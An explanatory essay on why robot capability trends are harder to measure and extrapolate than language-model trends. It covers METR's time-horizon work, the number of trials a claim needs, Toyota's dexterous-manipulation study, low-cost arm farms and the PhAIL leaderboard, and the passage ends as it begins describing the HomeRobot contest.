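# Why robot progress is harder to measure and extrapolate than language-model progress

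## What a capability trend needs, and what a robot test involves

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The classic example is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. A program has to classify what each photograph shows, and its score is the share it gets right. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* credits ImageNet with a key part in both driving and assessing the early progress of deep learning.

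Most language-model benchmarks are sets of questions stored in files. Every model gets the same questions, and a laboratory can rerun the test the day a new model comes out. Once enough models have been tested, a forecaster can plot their scores against release dates and extend the line. Robots have plenty of tests too, but these have produced few trends that anyone would extend with the same confidence, mostly because of what it takes to run a test on a machine that moves things.

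### The software time horizon

The trend line that forecasters of language models use most comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software work, and measured their length by how long they take people. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds; repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes; the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timing. They then ran 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks, about eight times each, and scored the runs with software.

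For every model they fitted a curve:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

t is the time a person needs for the task, h and β are numbers fitted to the model, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1 and natural logarithms, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a fifteen-minute one. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, whose horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

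The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for the company's o3 in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of roughly 3.4 a year. If the trend simply continued, it would reach tasks of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

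The rate has since gone up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, or growth of about 7-fold and 17-fold a year. METR's next revision, published that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

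### Five conditions for extending a line

Anyone who extends a capability trend line assumes five things about the underlying test: it stays the same, many systems have taken it over a period of years, repeating it takes little money or effort, its scale means something outside the test, and scores can still rise above the current best. METR's trend line for software tasks meets these conditions better than most, but it meets none of them perfectly.

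A capability trend needs an unchanged test because if the tasks change between two measurements, part of the difference in score comes from the tasks. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the chart included largely the same models. The measured horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR could at least see how large the effect was, because it ran 14 models on the new tasks and compared the results with the old ones.

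A long record with many systems also protects a forecaster against systematic errors in task length, which two or three points from one year can't do. If the tasks are all a bit too easy for their stated length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but by a similar factor, so the slope of the line hardly changes. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by treating the human timings as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. One possible bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, could still affect the slope, but testing for this requires data that METR has not released.

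Tests need to be easy to repeat because AI systems are erratic, which makes one run per task weak evidence, and because each new system must take the whole test again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a routine of six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs in total. This takes a day in theory but one to two weeks in practice, because the infrastructure breaks and people must check whether the model has cheated. However, the runs happen in parallel, and nobody has to clean up after each one.

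A capability trend also needs a scale that outsiders can interpret. They can learn almost nothing from a rise from 70% to 80% on some benchmark. They can learn more when AI goes from doing tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a day, though how much more is open to dispute. On METR's internal coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so "human time" depends heavily on who does the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the scale is also uneven. Difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

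The first condition to fail was room above the best score. Once the best systems solve nearly everything, the test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an example. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for its predecessor. But the interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had so few tasks that the model could not do. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

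A saturated test needs harder tasks, but adding them makes it a different test. METR can handle this because its tests are easy to repeat. It can add long tasks and then run older models on the new set. It can't rerun every older model, because companies withdraw some of them, but it can rerun enough to keep the trend line continuous.

### One robot trial, step by step

Researchers might test a robot arm on a table by instructing it to put a mug in a drawer. Each attempt is a trial (also called a rollout or episode), and the success rate is the share of trials that end with the task done.

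A robot test begins with a person placing the objects, and this step already makes it hard to keep the test unchanged. A software task starts from exactly the same files every time, but a mug starts within a centimetre or so of its previous position, perhaps with the handle turned a little or in different light. Another laboratory will have a different mug. Careful testers tape marks to the table and photograph the starting position, but this only approximates the identical starting conditions that software testers get automatically.

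Next the person starts the policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into actions. In current research, the policy is usually a trained neural network. Developers train a generalist policy on many tasks in the hope that it will follow new instructions or handle new objects. Many generalist policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output robot movements. A coding agent, by contrast, is a language model that controls the robot by writing and running code.

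A robot policy acts through an embodiment, meaning a particular body with its own arms, hands and cameras. Its test results therefore depend on hardware in a way that a language model's don't. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* lists joint positions, sensor placement, motor types, slack in the gears and heat among the things that often affect the result more than the algorithm does. This makes it hard to compare policies across years. To run a 2023 policy on a 2026 test, a laboratory needs the 2023 robot, or one so similar that the policy still works on it. The research arms and humanoids now in common use are far cheaper than what was available two or three years earlier, so many laboratories have presumably changed robots since. A fair comparison of complete commercial humanoids would look more like a sports event, with the machines loading dishwashers in the same kitchen, but the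 essay's author thinks the big companies have "too much to lose and too little to gain" by taking part.

Someone usually has to watch each attempt with a hand near the stop button, because the arm can break the mug or itself. Only a live attempt can show whether a policy recovers from its errors, because each movement changes what comes next. If the grip is slightly off, the mug may tilt and catch on the edge of the drawer, and a good policy will recover. It would be much easier to check whether the policy predicts a skilled operator's recorded movements, as an ImageNet-style test would, but the recording doesn't contain that situation.

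Somebody must decide whether a robot succeeded at a task. The robot may put a mug in a drawer but leave the drawer half open, drop the mug once and pick it up again, or need a person to nudge the mug back within reach. Two laboratories may count these cases differently, in which case their success rates measure different things. METR's original tasks avoided this problem because a program could score them. Language-model tests have the same problem when the tasks are messier. In the November 2026 revision, METR's staff had to judge the evaluations that models designed for them, and considered none useful.

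Even with perfect agreement, the result is a success rate for this mug and this drawer, which means little outside the test. The time a person needs is a less natural measure of difficulty for robot tasks than for software tasks. A person can put a mug in a drawer or do up a shirt button in a few seconds, but the two are probably not equally hard for a robot. METR has applied its time-horizon scale to one physical task, driving. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the time horizon for driving doubles only about 0.6 times a year.

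After the verdict, the person resets the scene by taking the mug out, closing the drawer, putting the mug back on its mark and returning the arm to its starting pose. If the task involves pouring water or slicing a cucumber, the person also has to mop up or fetch a new cucumber. The trial then has to be repeated many times, because a success rate from a handful of trials is mostly noise. If a trial and its reset take five minutes together, a thousand of them, about the number of runs in one METR evaluation, take 83 hours, or more than ten working days for one robot and one person. A second robot halves the time, but it has its own wear and a slightly different camera angle. Even a single robot changes over the course of a day as its motors heat up.

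A robot test can run out of headroom quickly, even though there is still a lot of housework that no robot can do. Each test has a fixed list of tasks, and its builders tend to choose ones that current robots sometimes complete, because a test on which every robot scores zero can't distinguish between them. Once robots complete most of those tasks reliably, the builders have to write a harder test. To link the old scores to the new ones, they have to run the old policies on the new test, using the old robots, which takes several more weeks of resets.

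### Simulators, and a surplus of benchmarks

A simulator removes much of this labour. It is a program that computes how a robot and the things around it would move, so resets take no manual work and a laboratory can run thousands of trials at once. But someone must describe the world to it. For a block-stacking test, instead of buying blocks, a researcher must set their mass and friction, make the contacts between them realistic, and write a rule for what counts as stacked. Simulated scenes also tend to have too little of the noise that real cameras and motors produce. The difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and on the physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap, and a trend in simulated scores is only as reliable as the evidence that this gap is small or at least steady.

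Robotics has many benchmarks. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of them, covering navigation, housework, handling objects, driving and drones. Each combines scenes, object models, physical rules, instructions, success conditions and scoring scripts, and a new version of any of these can change the scores. But the field has lacked comparable results over time, from the same tasks scored the same way on one year's robots and then on the next year's. Having many benchmarks does not fix this and may make it worse. Benchmarks differ in small ways that favour one method or another, so a developer can report the ones on which its own model does best, and a chart that combines these reports will partly reflect what developers chose to report.

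## Toyota Research Institute's 1,800 trials and the cost of testing real robots

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption behind most generalist policies, that broad pretraining on hundreds of tasks makes every later task easier to learn. The researchers, at the Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's laboratory for AI and robotics, ran 1,800 trials on physical robots and more than 47,000 in a simulator. On several tasks they still could not tell whether one policy performed better than another.

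### Blind trials from matched starting positions

The researchers first trained what they call a large behavior model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Roughly a third came from their own collection, which covers 532 tasks, and the rest from public datasets. In most of the demonstrations, a person controlled the robot remotely. The team then fine-tuned the model for one physical task at a time, with further training on between 49 and 533 demonstrations of that task. They compared each fine-tuned model with a single-task policy that had the same architecture and task demonstrations but no pretraining.

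Each robot worked at a table and had two arms, each with a two-fingered gripper, and up to six cameras. Three of the eight physical tasks were short and had been part of the pretraining: putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, turning a mug right side up, and pushing a coaster to a mug. The other five were new to the model and much longer: clearing a kitchen counter, setting a breakfast tray, cleaning a litter box, fitting a rotor to a bicycle wheel, and coring and slicing an apple. The apple task can take three minutes and ends with the robot wiping the knife, sheathing it and putting it away.

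The team deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for a success rate of about half, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The study's success rates are therefore a poor measure of how capable robots were in 2025. Barreiros and colleagues note that they could raise or lower the rates by changing the spread of starting positions or the number of demonstrations, so they put most weight on the differences between policies.

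The team tested each policy 50 times on each task under each condition. The short tasks ran under normal conditions and under changed ones, either at a different robot station or with unfamiliar objects and clutter. Testing three policies (fine-tuned, single-task, and pretrained without fine-tuning) on those eight combinations of task and condition took 1,200 trials. Testing two policies on the five long tasks took another 500. The last 100 trials tested two extra versions of the breakfast policy, fine-tuned on less data.

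An evaluator who knows which policy is running may slightly favor it when setting up the scene or judging the result. The team therefore grouped the trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy attempted the task from the same starting position, in a random order hidden from the evaluator. Before each attempt, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image laid over it. With this setup, slow changes such as shifting afternoon light affected all policies about equally.

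During each attempt, the evaluator answered a list of yes/no questions, such as whether the robot had cored the apple. The team used the answers to compute "task completion", the share of steps the robot completed. This separates a policy that nearly finishes from one that never picks up the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, a total that includes earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original success verdict in 2.31% of them.

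The researchers compared success rates with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each pair of results and stops once it is strong enough to show a difference. The test keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. Comparing three policies with one another takes three tests, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm, so the team required stronger evidence for each comparison.

### What pretraining changed

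Pooled over tasks, the fine-tuned policies beat the single-task policies in every setting, real and simulated. Results on individual tasks were less clear. On the kiwi task, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 82% of physical trials and the single-task policy in 44%, a gap large enough to detect easily with 50 trials per policy. On the mug task, the rates were 88% and 84%, a difference of two trials. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy was measurably better on two of the three short physical tasks, but on only three of 16 comparable tasks in the simulator. When the team changed the simulated lighting, colours and camera positions, it was measurably better on ten of the 16, so pretraining seems to help most when conditions differ from those in training.

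The fine-tuned policy had a measurably higher success rate than the single-task policy on two of the five long physical tasks, and measurably higher task completion on four. The single-task policy never set the whole breakfast tray. The pretrained model, fine-tuned on only 15% of the breakfast demonstrations, got further through the task than the single-task policy trained on all of them. Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained model was never measurably better than the single-task policy on a physical robot, and it was worse in three of eight comparisons.

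These comparisons don't account for chance differences between training runs. The team trained one copy of each policy, and a second copy trained on the same data from a different random start might do better or worse. Measuring this variation would require training several copies of each policy and giving each copy its own 50 trials per task. After the trials, the team also found that an error in their code had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. Because of the cost, they checked the effect in the simulator instead of repeating the physical trials. The error had little effect under normal conditions, but the corrected model did better under changed conditions. However, the simulator is an uncertain substitute for physical trials. On the kiwi task, for example, fine-tuned policies succeeded in only 9% of simulated trials.

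The research group Epoch AI treats the study as early evidence that robotics is going through a change that language modeling went through last decade, when fine-tuning a pretrained model became better than training a new model for each task. This seems right, but it doesn't tell a forecaster how fast robots are improving, because all the policies date from the same time. In the study, performance rises smoothly with the amount of pretraining data, but that curve is based on only four dataset sizes and only simulated trials. Forecasting from it would also require predicting how much robot data companies will collect.

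### How many trials a claim needs

Barreiros and colleagues warn that they could measure many of the effects only because they ran more trials than is usual, and that there is a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Their warning rests on simple arithmetic that applies to every success rate in robotics.

If a robot succeeds in seven out of ten trials, the best estimate of its true success rate, the rate it would show over unlimited trials, is 70%, but many other rates could easily have produced the same result. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, tabulates the 95% intervals for ten trials. With seven successes, the interval runs from 40% to 89%. Even with ten successes, it extends down to 72%.

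More trials narrow the interval, but slowly. A rough formula for the margin on either side is

margin ≈ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of trials. Since n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many trials. At a success rate of 50%, ten trials give a margin of about 31 percentage points and 100 trials a margin of 10. The Toyota study's 50 trials lie in between: Barreiros and colleagues put the full width of the interval at 20 to 30 points.

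A forecaster usually wants to know whether this year's policy is better than last year's, which is harder, because both success rates are uncertain. The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none (5% significance) and to ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of trials needed for each policy is then roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

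with p₁ and p₂ as the two true success rates. For 80% against 90%, this comes to 196, or about 200 trials per policy. *RoboLab* (2026), which presents a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task for resolving differences of less than ten points. That is on the low side, since 100 trials each would detect a rise from 80% to 90% only about half the time.

Results vary more when success rates are closer to 50%, so telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots. Smaller improvements take far more trials to detect, with about 900 per policy needed to tell 80% from 85%. Toyota's 1,800 physical trials would be just about enough to compare two policies this closely on a single task.

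These figures hold only if the trials are independent. *Physical AI* notes that trials that share a set-up, an operator or a long uninterrupted session may not be. If a camera slips in the morning and affects every later attempt, 100 trials provide less information than 100 independent trials would.

High reliability needs a different calculation, because a test may produce no failures at all. If a robot fails with probability q, the chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. After 20 such trials, the robot may still fail in about one attempt out of seven. To show that it succeeds 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs. Even at 99.9% reliability, a machine that packs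 1,000 boxes a day drops or misplaces about one every day.

### Hours and wages

The table below converts these numbers into working time. It again assumes five minutes per trial, split into two for the attempt and three for scoring and reset. It also assumes that one person, paid $40 an hour, works at one robot throughout.

| What the tester wants to show | Trials | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
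| A success rate near 50%, give or take 10 points | 100 | 8 | $330 |
| A rise from 80% to 90% | 400 | 33 | $1,300 |
| A rise from 60% to 70% | 712 | 59 | $2,400 |
| A rise from 80% to 85% | 1,800 | 150 | $6,000 |
| 99.9% reliability, if nothing fails | 3,000 | 250 | $10,000 |

Each row covers one task, and 250 hours are more than six working weeks. A large company could manage any of these totals to test one product, but a trend line needs many policies and several tasks. The 2025 software time-horizon chart began with 12 models. A robot chart with 12 policies, eight tasks and Toyota's 50 trials per policy on each task would take 4,800 trials, or 400 hours. Each result for a single task would still have an interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, though the intervals for pooled results would be narrower.

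The three-minute reset is a guess, and real reset times vary a lot with the task. The Toyota team found setup especially laborious for scenes with many objects, soft objects or messy materials, and for tasks that can't be undone, such as cutting fruit. Matching every object to a photograph also slowed each trial. The team recalibrated its robots every week and, partway through collecting its data, replaced the grippers, fingers and wrist cameras. It retired the old version of the robot and ran all the reported physical trials on the new one.

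For comparison, a language model answering 1,000 benchmark questions at 2,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments it produces) would generate two million tokens. At $10 per million, the run would cost $20, and nobody would have to be present. Tests in which a model works for hours on a software task cost much more, and some need people to grade the result, but they can still run in parallel, with nothing to reset.

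A robot tester also can't safely reuse last year's results. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight trials from the same positions. The policy had not changed, so something in its surroundings must have. If a new policy had been tested in the reorganised room and compared with the old score, the result would have included the effect of the move as well as any difference between the policies. To avoid this, a laboratory has to run the old policy again alongside the new one, which is why the comparisons in the table count trials for both.

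### Ten to twenty trials

Most published results come from far fewer trials than this. *PhAIL* (2026), a paper on a real-robot benchmark, surveys 13 papers on vision-language-action models from 2023 to 2025. They typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. OpenVLA and π0, two of the best-known models of that period, were tested in about ten physical trials per task, and Nvidia's GR00T N1 in 15. With 20 trials per policy, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a jump in success rate from 50% to nearly 90%, but will miss most smaller improvements.

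*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers and found a trial count in only 70. It found a success criterion in 98, and no two of these criteria were the same. The figures of 70 and 98 may be slightly low, because the survey could have overlooked some trial counts or criteria.

Small samples are less of a problem when differences are large. If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in only 2, that is enough to show the first is better, and early progress in a field often produces gaps this large. Several small studies can also be informative together if they all test the same thing. Robot progress is still hard to forecast because robot papers mostly test different things, and improvements tend to shrink as success rates approach 100%.

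Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who work at Toyota and Cornell University, don't recommend a minimum number of trials. Their own examples use about 17 to 28 per policy. They ask researchers to report the number of trials, the starting conditions, when each policy ran and how uncertain the result is. They also ask them to run competing policies in the same session, without telling the evaluator which is which, and to define success precisely before the test begins. When three of the colleagues watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down, two considered this a failure and the third a success.

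They recommend scoring intermediate steps as well, because a success rate alone discards much of the information from an expensive trial. One of their policies served a pancake in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, and usually failed when lifting it afterwards. Reporting these details takes little extra effort, but it doesn't narrow the intervals or make results from tests with different tasks directly comparable.

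### Cheap arms and automatic resets

Testers can run fewer trials by stopping once the answer is clear. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that needs up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods without losing accuracy. Even with the full 32% reduction, an evaluation that would have taken 400 trials would still take 272.

Running cheap robots in parallel saves more. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) presents a benchmark on a small "farm" of SO-101 arms, which are largely 3D-printable and cost about $150 each. A complete one-armed cell, with three cameras, a small computer and cardboard walls, costs $359, and a two-armed cell costs $477. The team used three cells in one room to test seven policies on 12 tasks, running each policy 30 times on each task. After removing two trials with faulty resets, they had 2,518 trials, more than the Toyota study reports.

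One operator looked after all three cells. Resetting and scoring took about ten seconds per trial, or seven hours for the whole benchmark, compared with 210 hours at the five minutes per trial assumed above. However, the team estimated the ten seconds afterwards, and the operator also had to monitor the cells while they ran, so the paid time was well above seven hours. One operator for three robots still requires much less labour than one for each.

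With about 360 trials per policy, the overall ranking is fairly informative. The policy π0.5 came first with a 47.6% success rate, and its predecessor π0 came second with 35.1%, a gap much too large to be noise. ACT and MolmoAct 2, at 19.2% and 18.9%, were one success apart. The results for single tasks come from 30 trials each and are much less certain. The ranking also depended on the kind of task. On the two-armed tasks, ACT succeeded in 2.5% of trials, and an older method called Diffusion Policy ranked second, compared with fourth overall.

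The farm is cheap partly because its tests control fewer conditions than Toyota's did. Operators varied the position of the objects without recording it and did not give each policy the same starting positions. Attempts had no fixed time limit, so an operator decided when to give up on one. The tests relied on the office's existing light. Some objects wore out during the tests, including a carton and the velcro on a cable. On one cell, the front camera was misaligned for every policy except MolmoAct 2. Each task ran on a single cell, so nobody knows whether a second cell, let alone another laboratory, would give the same success rates.

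Ten-second resets also limit what the farm can test. An operator can put a cube back or unfold a tea towel in that time, but can't restore a sliced apple or a dirty kitchen counter. If tasks become standard because they are quick to reset, trend lines will mostly cover short tasks that leave no mess. Each policy also gets 50 demonstrations of every task first, so the scores measure how well policies learn from a small, fixed amount of data, not how well they could perform with more data or on better arms.

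However, the team has released every trained policy it tested, along with the software needed to run it. The arms are cheap enough for a laboratory to keep a few spares for years. Researchers could therefore run the 2026 policies alongside those of 2028 on the same kind of arm. Measuring a trend requires this kind of comparison, which most robot tests make very difficult. So far the benchmark has results from only one round.

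Removing the operator would save more money. *ArmnetBench v0.1* describes AutoEval, a 2025 system by Zhou and colleagues that resets the scene itself and uses a trained model to decide whether the robot succeeded. A robot that needs five minutes per trial and never stops could complete 3,000 trials in ten and a half days, with almost no wages to pay. But the system must be able to undo whatever the policy did, including its failures. If a cup rolls off the table or breaks, a person has to step in. This again favours simple tasks with sturdy objects.

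Automatic scoring makes errors, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues did not consider it reliable enough in 2024. A few wrong verdicts hardly affect a comparison of two mediocre policies, as long as they don't favour one side, but they matter a great deal when the aim is to prove high reliability, even if people do the scoring. Toyota's evaluators and reviewers disagreed on 2.31% of the trials they both judged. A single real failure is enough to change the result of a 3,000-trial reliability test, and at Toyota's rate of disagreement such a test would produce about 70 disputed verdicts.

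## The PhAIL leaderboard and why robot results do not repeat across labs

Even a laboratory that runs enough trials learns only how a policy performs on its own robot, in its own room. For example, PhAIL (the Physical AI Leaderboard) tested four policies on one warehouse task with one type of robot, and which policy came first depended on where the testers put a camera and a box.

### Spoons, towels, scissors and batteries

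Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL in March 2026 (*Is Physical AI Ready?*, 2026). A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper moves items one at a time from one plastic box, called a tote, to another. It has a camera on its wrist and an external one that looks over its shoulder. A typical run has eight items and a time limit of four minutes. Software picks the next policy at random without showing the operator which one it is. The operator may step in only to stop something unsafe, such as the robot trying to put one tote inside the other.

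Positronic trained all four policies on the same 13 hours or so of demonstrations, with default settings for nearly everything. Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL* gives the results at launch:

| | Items per hour | Share of items moved | Minutes between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person, controlling the robot remotely | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
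| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

π0.5 was about 5% as fast as a person working by hand and 19% as fast as a person controlling the same arm. The comparison with remote control says more about the policy, because that person had to make do with the same arm and gripper. It is also the reference in *PhAIL*, the methodology paper that Positronic's founder, Sergey Arkhangelskiy, published in May. The paper's main score is

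score = T(person) / T(policy), where T = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt

F(t) is the share of items moved within t seconds. T is then the average time per item, with 240 seconds counted for any item that takes longer or that the robot loses for good. The person averaged 10.5 seconds and π0.5 averaged 77.7. Averaged over the four kinds of object, π0.5 scores 13.8%, with a 95% interval of 12.2% to 15.7%. GR00T scores 13.3%, which is too close to π0.5's score to tell which model is better from 165 runs of each.

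The winner depends on the measure. GR00T moved the most items within 30 seconds, π0.5 had the best main score, and ACT was the most likely to beat the person's time on an item. Recording completion times makes each run more informative. By comparing the whole curves F(t), Arkhangelskiy could reliably tell GR00T from ACT with 25 runs per object, and π0.5 from ACT with 30. Comparing success rates at a fixed deadline couldn't reliably separate either pair with that many runs.

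The last column of the table seems to count running out of time as a failure, and its figures rise if the testers allow more time. Positronic's launch post uses this column to say that the best model, π0.5, "needs operator intervention every four minutes", but operators stopped only about 4% of its runs.

None of the companies behind PhAIL made the policies, but all sell things that robot developers need. Positronic Robotics offers customers the same infrastructure that PhAIL runs on. Nebius rents out computing power for training robot models, much of it on chips from Nvidia, which makes GR00T. Toloka sells robot training data and data checking. All three would benefit if customers decided that robots need more data, computing and testing. This calls for some caution about the correlation of 0.96 that Positronic reported at launch between the amount of training data for an object and how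 fast policies move it. The figure comes from four objects, and spoons, which had the most data, may be easier to pick up than batteries.

Toloka says in *Measuring real-world performance in physical AI* that it independently verifies the outcome of every run. Arkhangelskiy's paper describes a more limited check. One reviewer, who was not blind to the policy, checked the 42% of runs in which the software and the operator disagreed on the number of items, and corrected the timings. But Positronic publishes video and logs of every run, so outsiders can check the results themselves.

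The company had planned to start adding other robots in the second quarter of 2026, but in August the PhAIL website still showed one task and four models. These scores are already old because the leading policies change quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which describes an index of robot benchmarks, reports that nine of the ten top-ranked policies in November had come out within the previous three months.

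### A camera on the wrong side

Between runs, the PhAIL testers varied which side of the table the target tote was on and which side the external camera was on. When the camera and target tote were on opposite sides, the other tote partly blocked the camera's view of the target.

| | Items moved, same side | Items moved, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 57.8% | 35.6% |
| π0.5 | 51.1% | 45.0% |
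| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% |

GR00T beats π0.5 by seven points when the camera and tote are on the same side and loses by nine when they are on opposite sides. A laboratory that used only one arrangement would have ranked either GR00T or π0.5 best, depending on the arrangement, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem. PhAIL found the effect only because its testers changed the arrangement on purpose and logged it for every run. The smaller drops for the other three policies could be partly chance.

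Positronic comments that a human operator "wouldn't notice these changes". The comparison is a little unfair, since a person at the table can look into the tote, but this also means the human reference can't correct for the camera. An object that is awkward to grip slows down both the person and the policy, so some of the difficulty cancels out in the ratio, whereas a blocked camera may slow down only the policy.

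### What else differs between laboratories

*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026) tested five released policies in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, changing one part of the robot at a time. Each policy had 120 trials per change. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Setup | X-VLA | π0.5 | OpenVLA | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 116 | 108 | 96 | 113 | 116 |
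| Different gripper | 3 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Original gripper, drawn to look like the other | 6 | 8 | 2 | 35 | 40 |
| Different arm, original gripper | 106 | 88 | 37 | 99 | 98 |
| Robot's base turned by 15° | 114 | 25 | 18 | 55 | 74 |
| Controller gain halved | 117 | 23 | 82 | 104 | 115 |

The new gripper was capable of the job, since it could lift the test object when following a script. For X-VLA and π0.5, a change in the gripper's appearance alone was enough to ruin performance. GR00T and τ0-VLA were less affected by the new appearance and lost more performance from the gripper's different length, shape and contact with objects. These results come from simulation and from policies tuned to one robot. Policies trained on many robots may be less fragile.

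A 15° rotation is a far larger error than a careful laboratory would make, but it shows which policies depend on good calibration. To correct for the rotation, Hwang and colleagues had the robot make six short test movements, measured how it responded, and adjusted the policy's commands to match. The four policies that issue relative movements then succeeded in 87 to 114 trials, without retraining. Laboratories that buy the same robot still need to calibrate it because, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) points out, two robots of the same model can differ in hardware and in how they carry out a command.

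Two laboratories can also get different results from the same checkpoint, the saved copy of a trained network, if they run it with different software or settings. π0.5 succeeded in 97.75% of simulated trials when it executed 10 movements before taking a new observation, as its documentation recommends, and in 91.25% when it executed 50, the number in its configuration file. OpenVLA scored from 68% to 88% on one set of tasks, depending on the simulator version and how the test drew its random numbers. The original papers mention neither setting. According to *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026), even a different graphics processor can change a checkpoint's score by several points on one simulated benchmark.

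Clean measurements of the effects of lighting, wear and task-specific tuning are harder to find. The Toyota researchers changed the lighting only together with colours and camera positions. The closest substitute for a test of wear is one in which Hwang and colleagues weakened the grip, cutting its force from 140 to about 20 newtons. GR00T's successes fell from 29 to 14 out of 100, while X-VLA and π0.5 hardly changed. Arkhangelskiy accepts that finding the best training settings for each policy could change PhAIL's ranking. A laboratory that tunes its own policy carefully and runs a competitor's on default settings will probably bias the comparison in its own favour, even if it does everything else right.

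Robot results can still be repeatable despite this variation. In *RoboDojo* (2026), three rounds of physical tests under one protocol gave overall success rates with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. This supports testing everyone's policies at one site.

### HomeRobot: 61 teams and nine trials

Researchers at Meta, Georgia Tech and other institutions tried this in an earlier contest, in 2023. They invited outsiders to write software for a home robot, which had to find a named object in an unfamiliar home, pick it up and put it somewhere else. Teams didn't need their own robot. They submitted their program packaged with everything it needed to run, and the organisers could use the same package in a simulator and on a physical robot.

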